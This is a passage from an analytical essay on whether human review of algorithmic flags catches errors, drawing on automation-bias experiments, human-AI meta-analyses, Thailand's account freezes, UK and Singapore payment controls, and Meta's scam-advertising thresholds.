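Experiments with officials do not consistently show automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever software recommends. Researchers in the Netherlands showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more willing to follow the algorithm than the expert. In a second study, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

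The researchers then repeated the test with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants, who did not accept advice selectively in this way. The researchers thought a recent national scandal over discriminatory software for childcare benefits had made the officials more cautious. If so, this is encouraging, though the caution came only after a scandal.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers advice from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the advice when it agreed with their own professional judgement, and explaining the advice had no effect on their trust. Officers like these would probably reject a recommendation that seemed absurd to them, but they would be much less likely to catch a plausible mistake, such as a match to someone who already looks to them like a fraudster.

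A larger experiment tested whether professionals would stop software from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The researchers work mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. About a third worked without AI, and another third received recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" program that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

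The professionals followed both programs equally often. Professionals without AI had slightly favoured women. The fair program removed this preference, while the generic program turned it into a preference for men. The generic program also shifted choices against Italians. The warning did not prevent these effects.

The reviewers often overrode both programs. Even when one applicant's grade was well above the other's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always doing so. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The reviewers overrode the software so often that its good advice earned them nothing, yet it still changed which kind of applicant they chose. The EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), presented the study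 as a reason to go beyond human checks on AI suggestions.

The professionals were severely handicapped because they saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic program used, could not ask for more, and never learned whether a choice had turned out well. Many people who review flags work under similar conditions.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

Individual experiments disagree, so it helps to pool them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, nearly all of which predate the current generation of language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI. Both use Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

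| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against whichever does better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the stronger of the two alone. The 2026 figure in the second row is based on 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never measured the AI by itself.

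In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI's advice were right 69% of the time. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its advice. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

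AI systems now beat most people at many more tasks, so more review work will resemble the hotel-review experiment. Requiring a person to approve every flag may then make decisions less accurate than the software's own, if that person reads the same file as the software and has the last word.

It is weaker where one kind of error does much more harm than the other. An accuracy score gives equal weight to a wrongful arrest and a missed offender. A reviewer who may only cancel the software's accusations will cancel some correct ones but can't accuse anyone the software cleared. That reviewer could be worth having even if total accuracy fell, given the ten-to-one weights used earlier for an arrest.

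The experiments also rarely gave people a separate job. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI produced an output and then a person decided the whole question. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, but that comparison was exploratory and can't establish the cause. For a suspicious payment, a sensible division would be for the software to score the transaction and the analyst to phone the customer.

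### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms (2021). He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies rely on, so the policies make faulty or controversial software look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. He says the blame falls instead on the employee who approved the decision, who did not choose the software and had little chance of catching its mistake.

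HMRC's insistence that its benefit suspensions were not automated, because staff made them, is close to what Green had in mind.

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process. Under this proposal, HMRC would have had to defend its pilot's error rate in public.

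A defender of human review can answer that the evidence counts against bad review rather than review in general. In the bird experiment, people caught many of the machine's mistakes, and in the Dutch studies, officials did not blindly obey. Public approval of a system can also address only its overall performance. A detective with the right records discovered that Mark's photographs were for a doctor, which no legislature could have done. Approval by a committee can become a formality too, especially if the committee sees only the vendor's test results.

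Green could reply that reviewers may be willing to disagree with software without being able to spot its errors. The Italian and German professionals constantly disagreed with theirs and gained nothing by it. The reply seems right, so an organisation should have to show that its own reviewers catch mistakes before it relies on them as a safeguard.

There is still disagreement about what to do without evidence that reviewers catch errors. A bank may reasonably keep an untested reviewer for brief payment holds, where a weak check does little harm and may do some good. For an arrest or a finding of fraud, Green has the better argument, because an ineffective reviewer makes a wrong accusation more credible. The accused person would be better off if everyone knew that nobody had checked the accusation.

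### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

Organisations often respond to a bad decision by adding another reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two people tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose that each of them wrongly approves a share *e* of the false flags, and that a referral needs both approvals. The share of false flags that gets past both is

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e),

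where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both reviewers always make the same ones.

The hypothetical chatbot company has about 100,000 false flags and 990 true ones. Suppose each reviewer approves 10% of the false flags and 95% of the true ones.

| Reviewers | Innocent people referred | Real planners referred | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 940 | 9% |
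| Two, identical errors (ρ = 1) | 10,000 | 940 | 9% |
| Two, partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) | 5,500 | 920 | 14% |
| Two, independent errors (ρ = 0) | 1,000 | 890 | 47% |

A second reviewer whose errors are independent of the first's would repeat a given mistake 10% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 55%, so the second reviewer catches far fewer mistakes while the company pays the same wages.

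Experiments on visual search give some idea of which errors a second look can correct. People searching for a letter T among Ls miss 5% to 10% of the targets. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes earlier work in which those misses were largely random, so missing a target once barely changed the chance of missing it again in the same display. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports another experiment in which, for some displays, people missed the same target on both viewings 12.8% of the time, compared with 6.8% if the misses had been random. A second look therefore works well against lapses of attention but poorly when the case itself is misleading, as with Michigan's averaged wages.

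Using a language model as the second reviewer doesn't automatically avoid the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, for example, AI agents found the papers, screened about 15,500 records and extracted the results. A second agent, built on a model from a different family, reviewed a sample of their work and largely agreed with it. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families may still make similar errors, so agreement between them does not prove they are right. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but even if they had found no mistakes at a stage, a sample of that size could not rule out an error rate of nearly 10%.

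A second model can review flags cheaply, read every file twice, and work through 99 false alarms without boredom affecting its review of the next flag. But if it reads only what the classifier read, it has no new evidence, so an organisation would usually gain more from giving its second reviewer different records than from buying a different model.

### Designing a better review

Review helps most when it adds new information, so the organisation should decide in advance which source would reveal each common kind of mistake, as HMRC did with payroll records in its pilot.

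It also helps if reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Even Green accepts that this can improve their decisions. This is hard to do with flags, because reviewers know that the software has flagged every file in the queue. The organisation could mix in files that the software didn't flag. If one file in five were unflagged, the workload would rise by a quarter, but reviewers could no longer treat a file's presence in the queue as evidence, and they might find some cases the software missed.

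Many countries require airport software that projects fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags, alerts screeners when they have spotted one, and identifies those who need more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a real T in 10% of the displays. About half the students also saw 50 planted targets scattered among 250 ordinary displays, with feedback after each. The others saw a block of extra displays, half of which contained a target. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

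The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. It also seemed to come from making targets feel more common, rather than from the feedback alone. Copying this approach could require many planted cases. The scattered targets raised the overall share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25%, the invented chatbot company would have to add about 32,000 fake threats to its 101,000 flags. Earlier results are mixed too. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but these also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found planted cases no better than having two people screen each image.

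Planting cases to measure reviewers takes much less effort. If a reviewer catches 80% of 200 planted cases, the organisation knows the true rate to within about six percentage points. It should plant both guilty cases and innocent ones, such as a medical photograph or a grocer's regular deposits, because otherwise a reviewer who approves everything the machine flags would get a perfect score.

Reviewers also need time. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people became worse at noticing that two photographs showed different people, both under time pressure and over a single long session. This is the kind of mistake that leads to wrongful arrests. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green making a similar point about banned Gmail accounts, where he said the overseers "are on a tight schedule". An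 organisation that can't staff a proper review of every flag could raise the classifier's cut-off until its reviewers can keep up. A higher cut-off will miss some wrongdoing, as tired reviewers would, but the organisation can at least choose and measure what the cut-off misses.

None of this helps if reviewers can't overrule the software. In interviews and workshops after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, thirteen of the professionals who had taken part saw themselves as representing their employer, showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer advice on when to override the software. They were a small group of volunteers, but their attitude is understandable. An analyst who clears a customer later convicted of fraud may have to explain the decision, while one who approves a wrongful closure probably won't. Managers can reduce this imbalance by reviewing approvals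 as often as refusals. If a team approves every flag, managers can plant innocent cases to find out whether the software is unusually accurate or the reviewers have stopped refusing.

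## Payment holds and Thailand's mass account freezes

Even a well-designed review takes a few minutes, and a bank may not have that long to stop a scam. In Thailand, scammers took an average of three minutes to move half of what they stole, while victims took 19 to 25 hours to report the theft, according to Khaosod English's *Thailand Requires Banks to Cap Most Online Transfers at $1,500 Daily* (2025). If scammers kept moving half of the remaining money every three minutes, about a tenth of the stolen total would be left after ten minutes.

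The victim usually pays into a mule account, a bank account that criminals use to receive or pass on stolen money, with or without its owner's knowledge. Instant transfers arrive within seconds, so whoever controls the account can quickly split the money among several others, and repeat this before turning it into cash, cryptocurrency or goods. If each account pays three more, four rounds spread the money over 81 accounts, probably at several banks. An analyst who reviews the first transfer five minutes later may be able to trace the money but can't stop most of it. Software therefore has to act before the payment leaves or very soon after it arrives.

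### How a bank scores a payment

When a customer presses "send", the bank's software estimates the probability of fraud. The estimate depends on whether the amount is unusual for this customer, whether the customer has paid this recipient before, which device sent the instruction, and what the bank knows about the receiving account. Some banks also score how people use the app. *Stopping the getaway car*, by BioCatch, which sells such software, treats hesitation and corrections as possible signs that someone is acting on a criminal's instructions, and repeated balance checks as a sign of a money mule waiting for funds. These are reasonable clues, but people with arthritis also type hesitantly, and anyone waiting for their wages may keep checking their balance.

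The bank can then approve the payment, show a warning, hold the payment while someone phones the customer, or refuse it. The best choice depends on the probability of fraud and the amount at stake. The costs and success rates in the table are invented.

| Response | Scams stopped | Cost to an honest customer | Best range of fraud probability for £2,000 | Best range for £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
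| Approve | 0% | £0 | Below 0.1% | Below 5% |
| Warn | 20% | £0.50 | 0.1% to 1.6% | 5% to 39% |
| Hold and phone | 80% | £20 | 1.6% to 41% | 39% to 97% |
| Refuse | 100% | £300 | Above 41% | Above 97% |

A hold saves £1,200 more than a warning on average if the £2,000 payment is a scam, and costs £19.50 more if it is honest. If *p* is the probability of a scam, the hold is better when *p* × 1,200 > (1 − *p*) × 19.50, or when *p* is above about 1.6%. At 2%, the bank would hold 49 honest customers' payments for every scam, which would be right if each hold really cost an honest customer only £20. If the true cost were £200, the threshold would rise to about 14%.

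A bank can also slow payments down without suspecting anyone. In August 2025 the Bank of Thailand, the central bank, announced a daily transfer limit of 50,000 baht (about $1,500) for many customers. Victims who sent more than that in one transfer made up 22% of cases but 76% of losses, according to globe.co.th's *BoT sets new mobile banking transfer caps to combat fraud*. The average loss in June was 114,000 baht, which would take three days to send under the limit, and most victims report the scam sooner. Customers with an established record can keep higher limits, which spares many honest people the restriction but leaves some with large savings exposed to large losses.

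### How tracing reached ordinary merchants

Thailand also pursues money that has already left the victim's account. In September 2025 investigators and banks traced it further along the chain of transfers, and the central bank acknowledged that this had led to more account suspensions, according to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025). Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the central bank, said the freezes affected only accounts that had received money from mule accounts. Honest shopkeepers can also receive such money, so their accounts can be frozen too.

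In The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025), a police commander explained that scammers had begun to buy goods from ordinary vendors with stolen money and resell them for cash. If a scammer buys a fridge with 30,000 baht of a victim's money, the shopkeeper has made an ordinary sale, but the shop's account has now received stolen money. Banks also automatically froze accounts that suddenly received large sums from unusual sources, and an appliance seller may receive such a payment in the normal course of business.

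The commander added that some vendors had colluded with scammers by staging fake sales for a commission. A fake sale can leave the same payment records as a real one, so tracing the money more carefully won't distinguish them. Someone has to ask for other evidence that might, such as a delivery receipt or a photograph of the fridge.

### A held sum and a frozen account

Wisit Wisitsora-at, the senior civil servant at Thailand's digital economy ministry, objected to the word "freeze". He said in The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025) that banks were suspending only the amount that had come from a suspicious account, and that the customer could use the rest of the balance. A full freeze required a formal order under the Criminal Procedure Code. The suspension could last at most seven days unless police found grounds for a seizure.

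The difference matters a great deal to a customer with 200,000 baht in the bank and 500 on hold. It matters less to a trader who spends money soon after receiving it. In some cases, police told a bank to freeze more than the account contained, and the balance showed as negative. If the shopkeeper had spent most of the fridge money on new stock and had 10,000 baht left, a hold of 30,000 would put the balance at minus 20,000. The next 20,000 baht of sales might only bring it back to zero, so the shopkeeper would have no money to spend even though the bank had held only one payment.

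A technical error unrelated to fraud caused some of the strange balances. On 1 September it left some accounts showing outdated figures, and the banks corrected it the next day.

### Where the three million comes from

The figure of three million frozen accounts is older than the September crisis. On 19 August, The Nation's *Bank of Thailand to limit daily transfers to 50,000 baht* (2025) reported that over 3 million accounts had been suspended as of July, "with 177,000 accounts linked to fraudulent activities". BioCatch later said all three million were suspended in the first half of 2025, but the figure looks more like a running total. Thairath's *DE Ministry Cracks Down on Over 3.5 Million Horse Accounts* (2026) gives 3.56 million for the end of March 2026 ("horse accounts" are mule accounts). That is an increase of at most 16,000 a week since July, whereas three million in six months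 would have been about 115,000 a week.

Other totals cover different periods and agencies. Khaosod English's *Thai Police Crack Down on over 500,000 Mule Accounts* (2025) reports a total that police gave in January 2025. The Pattaya News' *Central Regulator Bank of Thailand to Take Urgent Action* (2025) has figures from the government's Anti-Online Scam Operation Centre and from a minister. Regulation Asia's *Bank of Thailand* covers the first months after a new cybercrime decree, and Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026) gives a later government count.

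| Accounts | Period | What the figure seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500,000 | Up to January 2025 | Mule accounts, according to police |
| 547,558 | November 2023 to February 2025 | Suspensions through the scam centre |
| Over 1.66 million | Up to some point in early 2025 | Freezes by all agencies |
| Nearly 182,000 | 14 April to 20 July 2025 | Freezes after the new decree |
| Over 3 million | Up to July 2025 | Running total of suspensions |
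| About 10,000 a week | September 2025 | New suspensions |
| 3.56 million | Up to March 2026 | The running total, updated |
| Over 351,000 | October 2025 to June 2026 | Accounts closed |

The 182,000 freezes average about 13,000 a week, and the 351,000 closures about 9,000. The central bank's September figure of 10,000 a week is therefore ordinary, and officials said at the time that it had not risen significantly. But they also said that wider tracing had suspended more accounts, which is hard to reconcile with a steady total. The total may have barely changed while more of the accounts belonged to merchants, who complained loudly.

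At these rates it would take years to reach three million. The rest may come from a change the central bank announced in June 2024, when it began to apply its controls to people instead of single accounts (Bank of Thailand and Thai Bankers' Association, joint press statement, 2024). If the 177,000 are really people, they had an average of about 17 suspended accounts each, and the equivalent figure for March 2026 is about 14. That is a lot for an ordinary customer, but perhaps not for someone who opens accounts to sell them.

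None of these totals shows how many suspensions were mistakes. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports that on 14 September officials reviewed just over 100 complaints and released 11 accounts, and that most of the others had a direct link to the stolen money. Separately, more than 1,300 people had asked for help, and about 10% of the 300 who had supplied the necessary details got their money released.

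The low number of releases does not show that 90% of the suspensions were correct. A review that looks for a direct link to stolen money will repeat the original error, because the seller of the fridge also has such a link. In Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025), Daranee blamed the low number on "verification limitations" and did not say that the other customers were guilty. To estimate the error rate, officials would have to take a random sample of suspended accounts and ask each owner what the payment was for.

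### Cash only

Complaints spread on social media over the weekend of 13 September, and people queued at cash machines across the country (Khaosod English, *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong*, 2025). Shops put up signs refusing transfers. An electronics seller in Uthai Thani stopped taking QR code payments because "we can't know which customer is genuine or not" (The Phuket News, *Lawmakers aim to end wrongful bank account freezes*, 2025). In January 2026 the central bank confirmed that fear of the freezes had caused unusually large cash withdrawals in September, and said payments had returned to normal by October (Thairath, *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025*, 2026).

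Thailand has about 12 million mobile banking users, so 10,000 suspensions a week would affect roughly one in 1,200 of them. Many more people changed how they paid or got paid. A bank that sets its threshold for flagging accounts by looking at one customer at a time will overlook this disruption, because it mostly affects people whose accounts the software never flagged.

### From seven days to a few hours

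On 15 September the central bank and the Thai Bankers' Association promised to release innocent customers' money within four hours, or one working day at most. Releases had previously taken three to seven days. Police set their own target, which Pattaya Mail's *Royal Thai Police order 12-hour review to unfreeze wrongly blocked bank accounts* reported as 12 hours and Khaosod English reported as two.

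The shortest figure seems to be the length of one review round. Rounds were to start at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 7 p.m., so a trader who complained at 8 p.m. would wait 15 hours for the next one and might have an answer by 1 p.m. That is much faster than a week, but a breakfast stall would still lose a morning's trade. Banks also agreed to notify customers the same night their accounts were suspended, and the central bank said it was building a system to release innocent customers' accounts without waiting for a complaint.

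A government regulation that took effect on 12 August 2026 lets victims of tech crimes claim refunds through the Anti-Money Laundering Office without a court order. The office publishes details of the accounts involved, and victims and account holders then have 90 days to file claims or objections. A committee decides, and anyone who disagrees with its decision has 30 days to go to a civil court (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Thailand Establishes New Refund Process for Victims of Tech Crimes*, 2026).

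An account holder who objects must provide evidence that the money is unrelated to the crime. The shopkeeper who sold the fridge may be unable to do so, having proof only that the sale was honest. The victim and the shopkeeper are both innocent, but the scammer has the fridge, so returning the 30,000 baht to the victim moves the loss to the shop. A better test would be whether the recipient gave something of fair value in good faith.

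The government also wants wider freezes. Draft criteria that officials described in August would suspend all accounts, at every bank, of anyone identified as the owner of a mule account, and would freeze high-risk accounts before any victim complains (Thairath's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds via AMLO* (2026)). In September the central bank announced a framework for banks to exchange transaction data and freeze suspicious accounts (Thailandblog's *Thaise banken gaan gegevens delen om rekeningen te bevriezen* (2026)). Sharing data could help banks trace stolen money faster and perhaps notice that a supposed mule is a shop with years of normal sales, but it could also let one bank's mistake shut a customer out of all the others.

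### Britain's delay and Singapore's order

Thailand's suspensions mostly affect people who receive money. Britain and Singapore have given banks and police more power to stop payments by the sender, who may be about to become a fraud victim.

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours beyond the usual limit of the end of the next business day (DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024)). The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), counts the 72 hours in business days, so a payment ordered on a Thursday could wait until the following Wednesday. According to the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has been dishonest, and an unusual payment isn't enough by itself. The bank may use the delay only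 to contact the payer or others who can help it decide, and must release the payment as soon as it establishes that the payment should go through. It must also explain the delay to the payer by the end of the next business day, unless explaining it would be unlawful or the bank suspects the payer of taking part in the fraud.

The delay supports a rule that began three weeks earlier. When a scammer tricks a customer into sending money, the banks must repay up to £85,000 unless the customer was grossly negligent, though they may deduct an excess of up to £100. LBC reports 188,000 claims within the rule in its first year, about 3% of which were rejected because the customer had not taken enough care. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £249.6 million in the year to March 2026.

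An independent evaluation found that losses to these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, and that the share of losses repaid rose from 54% to 65% (Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026)). The regulator puts the share repaid in early 2026 at 89%, but counts only scams that qualify for repayment. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that the evaluation undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims can take months to notice. The repayment rule and the power to delay payments were introduced in the same month, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

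Figures on wrongly delayed payments are much weaker. Before the change, the Treasury estimated that between 2.7 million and 16.4 million payments, or 0.04% to 0.24% of the total, would raise a possible fraud alert. An earlier draft gave a range of 16 million to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The committee wanted the Treasury to explain how much of its split between scams and "false flags" came from data and how much from the industry's judgement, and rated its monitoring plan as weak. The FCA expects banks to record the reason for each delay, its length and whether the payment went through, but they need to provide these records only on request.

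Those records matter because the repayment rule, like the laws on reporting suspicious customers, gives banks a reason to overreact. Missing a scam can cost a bank thousands of pounds, while wrongly delaying a payment costs it only the interest and charges its customer incurs from the delay.

Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since July 2025, a police officer makes the decision before accounts are restricted. An officer who reasonably believes that someone is about to send money to a scammer can order banks to restrict that person's own accounts. The order blocks transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit for up to 30 days, and police can extend it. It is meant for people who refuse to believe they are being scammed. They can ask the police for access to their money for living expenses and can appeal the order to the Commissioner of Police.

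| | Thai suspension | British delay | Singapore's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose money | The recipient's | The payer's | The likely victim's |
| Who acts first | A bank or the authorities, sometimes through software | A bank, often after a software alert | A police officer |
| First time limit | Seven days | Four business days | 30 days |
| What the customer can still use | The rest of the balance, if there is any | The rest of the balance | Money that the police allow |

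The British delay works best when a phone call is enough to convince the victim that they are being scammed. Romance scammers can deceive their victims for much longer. UK Finance says these victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what has happened, and a determined victim whose bank refuses a payment can try another bank. Singapore's order can cover several banks and lasts long enough for family or police to change the person's mind. But it takes away an adult's control over their money for a month because an officer disagrees with how they want to spend it. Sometimes the officer will be wrong and the supposed scammer will be a real partner abroad. It makes sense for an official to decide before such an order takes effect, and for a bank to delay a single payment first and phone afterwards. An appeal from one police officer to a more senior one is a weaker safeguard than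 an appeal to a court.

### What the bank can't give back

Releasing held money doesn't undo all the consequences of an automatic hold, although such holds are usually defended as reversible. A durian and seafood seller in Khon Kaen told reporters that 70% to 80% of her daily sales came by bank transfer and that she couldn't buy stock if her account were frozen. Suppose a trader like her sells 10,000 baht of fruit a day and spends 8,000 of it on the next day's stock. If the bank holds all her money for two days, she can't restock and loses 4,000 baht in profit, which she doesn't recover when the bank releases the full amount it held.

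A British bank that wrongly delays a rent payment must cover the late fee, but the FCA's guidance excludes wider losses, such as an investment that the customer missed. A tenant who loses a flat because the deposit arrived late would probably get no compensation for that loss. The rule also protects only the bank's own customer, so if the bank delays a small employer's payroll, workers who go overdrawn seem to have no claim under it.

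The harm also grows with time, so a longer hold should require stronger evidence. Suppose that holding an honest £2,000 payment does £5 of harm in the first few hours, £100 by the next day and £1,000 after a week. Under the threshold formula, the probability of fraud must be above about 0.25% to justify the hold at first, almost 5% by the next day and 33% after a week. A bank that puts the probability at 3% can reasonably hold the payment for an afternoon, but should release it by the next day unless someone has found another reason for concern.

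An automatic hold is therefore defensible if it covers only the disputed sum and ends automatically unless a person extends it for a recorded reason. The bank should tell the customer at once and make someone who can release the money reachable at any time. If the hold would empty the account, the bank should leave enough for food, rent and a trader's next delivery. It should also pay for the ordinary losses its mistakes cause, since otherwise it has little reason to avoid making them. It should publish how many of its holds were wrong.

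Reviewing 10,000 suspensions a week would take about 42 full-time employees across all of Thailand's banks at ten minutes per review, or 250 at an hour per review. Neither is an enormous staff, and a country that can't provide enough reviewers should suspend fewer accounts.

Freezing all of someone's accounts leaves them with nothing to live on while the banks sort out the mistake. A doctor at a government hospital in Bangkok found nine of his accounts frozen, including those that received his salary. He said a gang had used his ID number to open an electronic wallet, which had then received stolen money. The authorities could have frozen only the wallet until someone checked whether the phone number and photograph registered with it were his.

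## Platforms that remove scam accounts and advertisements

Many scams that banks try to stop at the point of payment begin with an advertisement or a message on social media. A British regulator linked Meta's products to 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, according to the Reuters articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. If a platform removes a fake investment advertisement before anyone sees it, nobody loses money to it and no bank has to freeze an account. But platforms handle too many advertisements and accounts for people to approve every removal, and the suspected scammers are often paying customers.

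### Meta's 95% threshold

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, those with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

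Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. The company banned advertisers only if that probability was at least 95%. Those below the threshold that it still considered likely scammers faced "penalty bids", which raised the price they had to pay to win auctions for advertising space. They would reach fewer people, but Meta would earn more from each advertisement it still sold them.

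Other rules limited what Meta's staff could do. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

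Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. He said that in tests the penalty bids had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's revenue.

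### Whom the threshold protects

Under the threshold formula, a 95% cut-off implies that banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer in business. That is higher than the 90% that American judges gave, on average, for proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a scammer would take $20,000 from victims before someone else stopped them, the cut-off makes sense only if a wrongful ban does $380,000 of harm. A ban might do that much damage to a company that finds all its customers through Facebook, but probably not to most small shops.

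If Meta counts only its own losses, missing a scammer costs it little apart from the risk of a fine, because the victims lose the money and the scammer pays Meta. According to one document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the legally riskier scam advertisements, and this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. A company that reasoned this way would also choose a very high threshold, so the 95% figure alone doesn't show whom Meta was trying to protect.

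The revenue limit is stronger evidence than the 500 strikes. Meta counted income lost from scam advertisements toward the limit, as well as income lost from "benign" ones it blocked by mistake. If the limit had been meant to protect honest advertisers, only the benign ones would have counted. False flags partly excuse the 500 strikes. If software wrongly flags one advertisement in a thousand, an honest company that runs 100,000 of them will get about 100 false flags. But a limit based on the share of a company's advertisements that the software flagged would solve this problem without giving big spenders special treatment.

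The threshold also didn't protect honest advertisers from the penalty bids. If the software correctly rates 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be scammers, about ten of them are honest and pay the surcharge too. The surcharge may even hurt them more than it hurts scammers. If it came to $6 a sale, an honest shop that makes $5 on each sale would lose money, while a scammer who takes $25 and ships nothing would still keep $19. Meta keeps the surcharge, so like Michigan's unemployment agency it can earn money from its false positives. Stone's evidence that overall revenue fell slightly suggests that earning this money wasn't the main purpose. Still, the rules together seem to have protected Meta's revenue better than they protected honest advertisers.

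### Identity checks, reduced reach and pauses

A platform has several options short of a ban. The figures below are invented and are based on a scam advertiser who would take $20,000 from victims if the platform did nothing.

| Response | Cost to an honest advertiser | Victims' losses prevented | Better than doing nothing if the probability of fraud is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | $40 | $5,000 | 0.8% |
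| Show the advertisements to half as many people | $1,000 | $10,000 | 9% |
| Pause the account until someone reviews it | $3,000 | $18,000 | 14% |
| Permanent ban | $100,000 | $20,000 | 83% |

Compared with a pause, an immediate ban saves victims another $2,000 but costs an honest advertiser another $97,000. Software should therefore ban an advertiser immediately only if the probability of fraud is above about 98%. On these numbers, Meta's 95% threshold is not too high for a permanent automatic ban. But advertisers below that threshold could keep running their advertisements at a higher price, even though a pause would have been justified at a much lower probability of fraud.

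Taiwan and Singapore require platforms to verify advertisers' identities. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements there by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports a 96% fall in investment scam advertisements after it tightened its rules, but it also built its own scanning system and a portal for public reports, so identity checks don't account for all of the decline. According to Meta's documents, verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue. The documents also show that when Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its systems delivered their advertisements to more people elsewhere. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that verified advertisers now provided 70% of the company's revenue.

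Pausing a suspected scam advertisement protects users only if the platform does it before human review. Meta gave special protection to advertisements bought through its main Chinese agencies. When software flagged one, it stayed up until an employee had reviewed it, which might take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach huge audiences. Requiring human approval for removals therefore protected scammers. Taking a flagged advertisement down before review would cost an honest business a day or two of sales.

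Meta describes an automatic 24-hour hold on all advertisements before publication, according to disinfocode.eu, where platforms report on their efforts against disinformation. But Horwitz tested the system with advertisements bought through resellers of protected accounts, and they began to go live within 20 minutes. The advertisements promised investors 10% a week.

### Removals and lawsuits since the Reuters report

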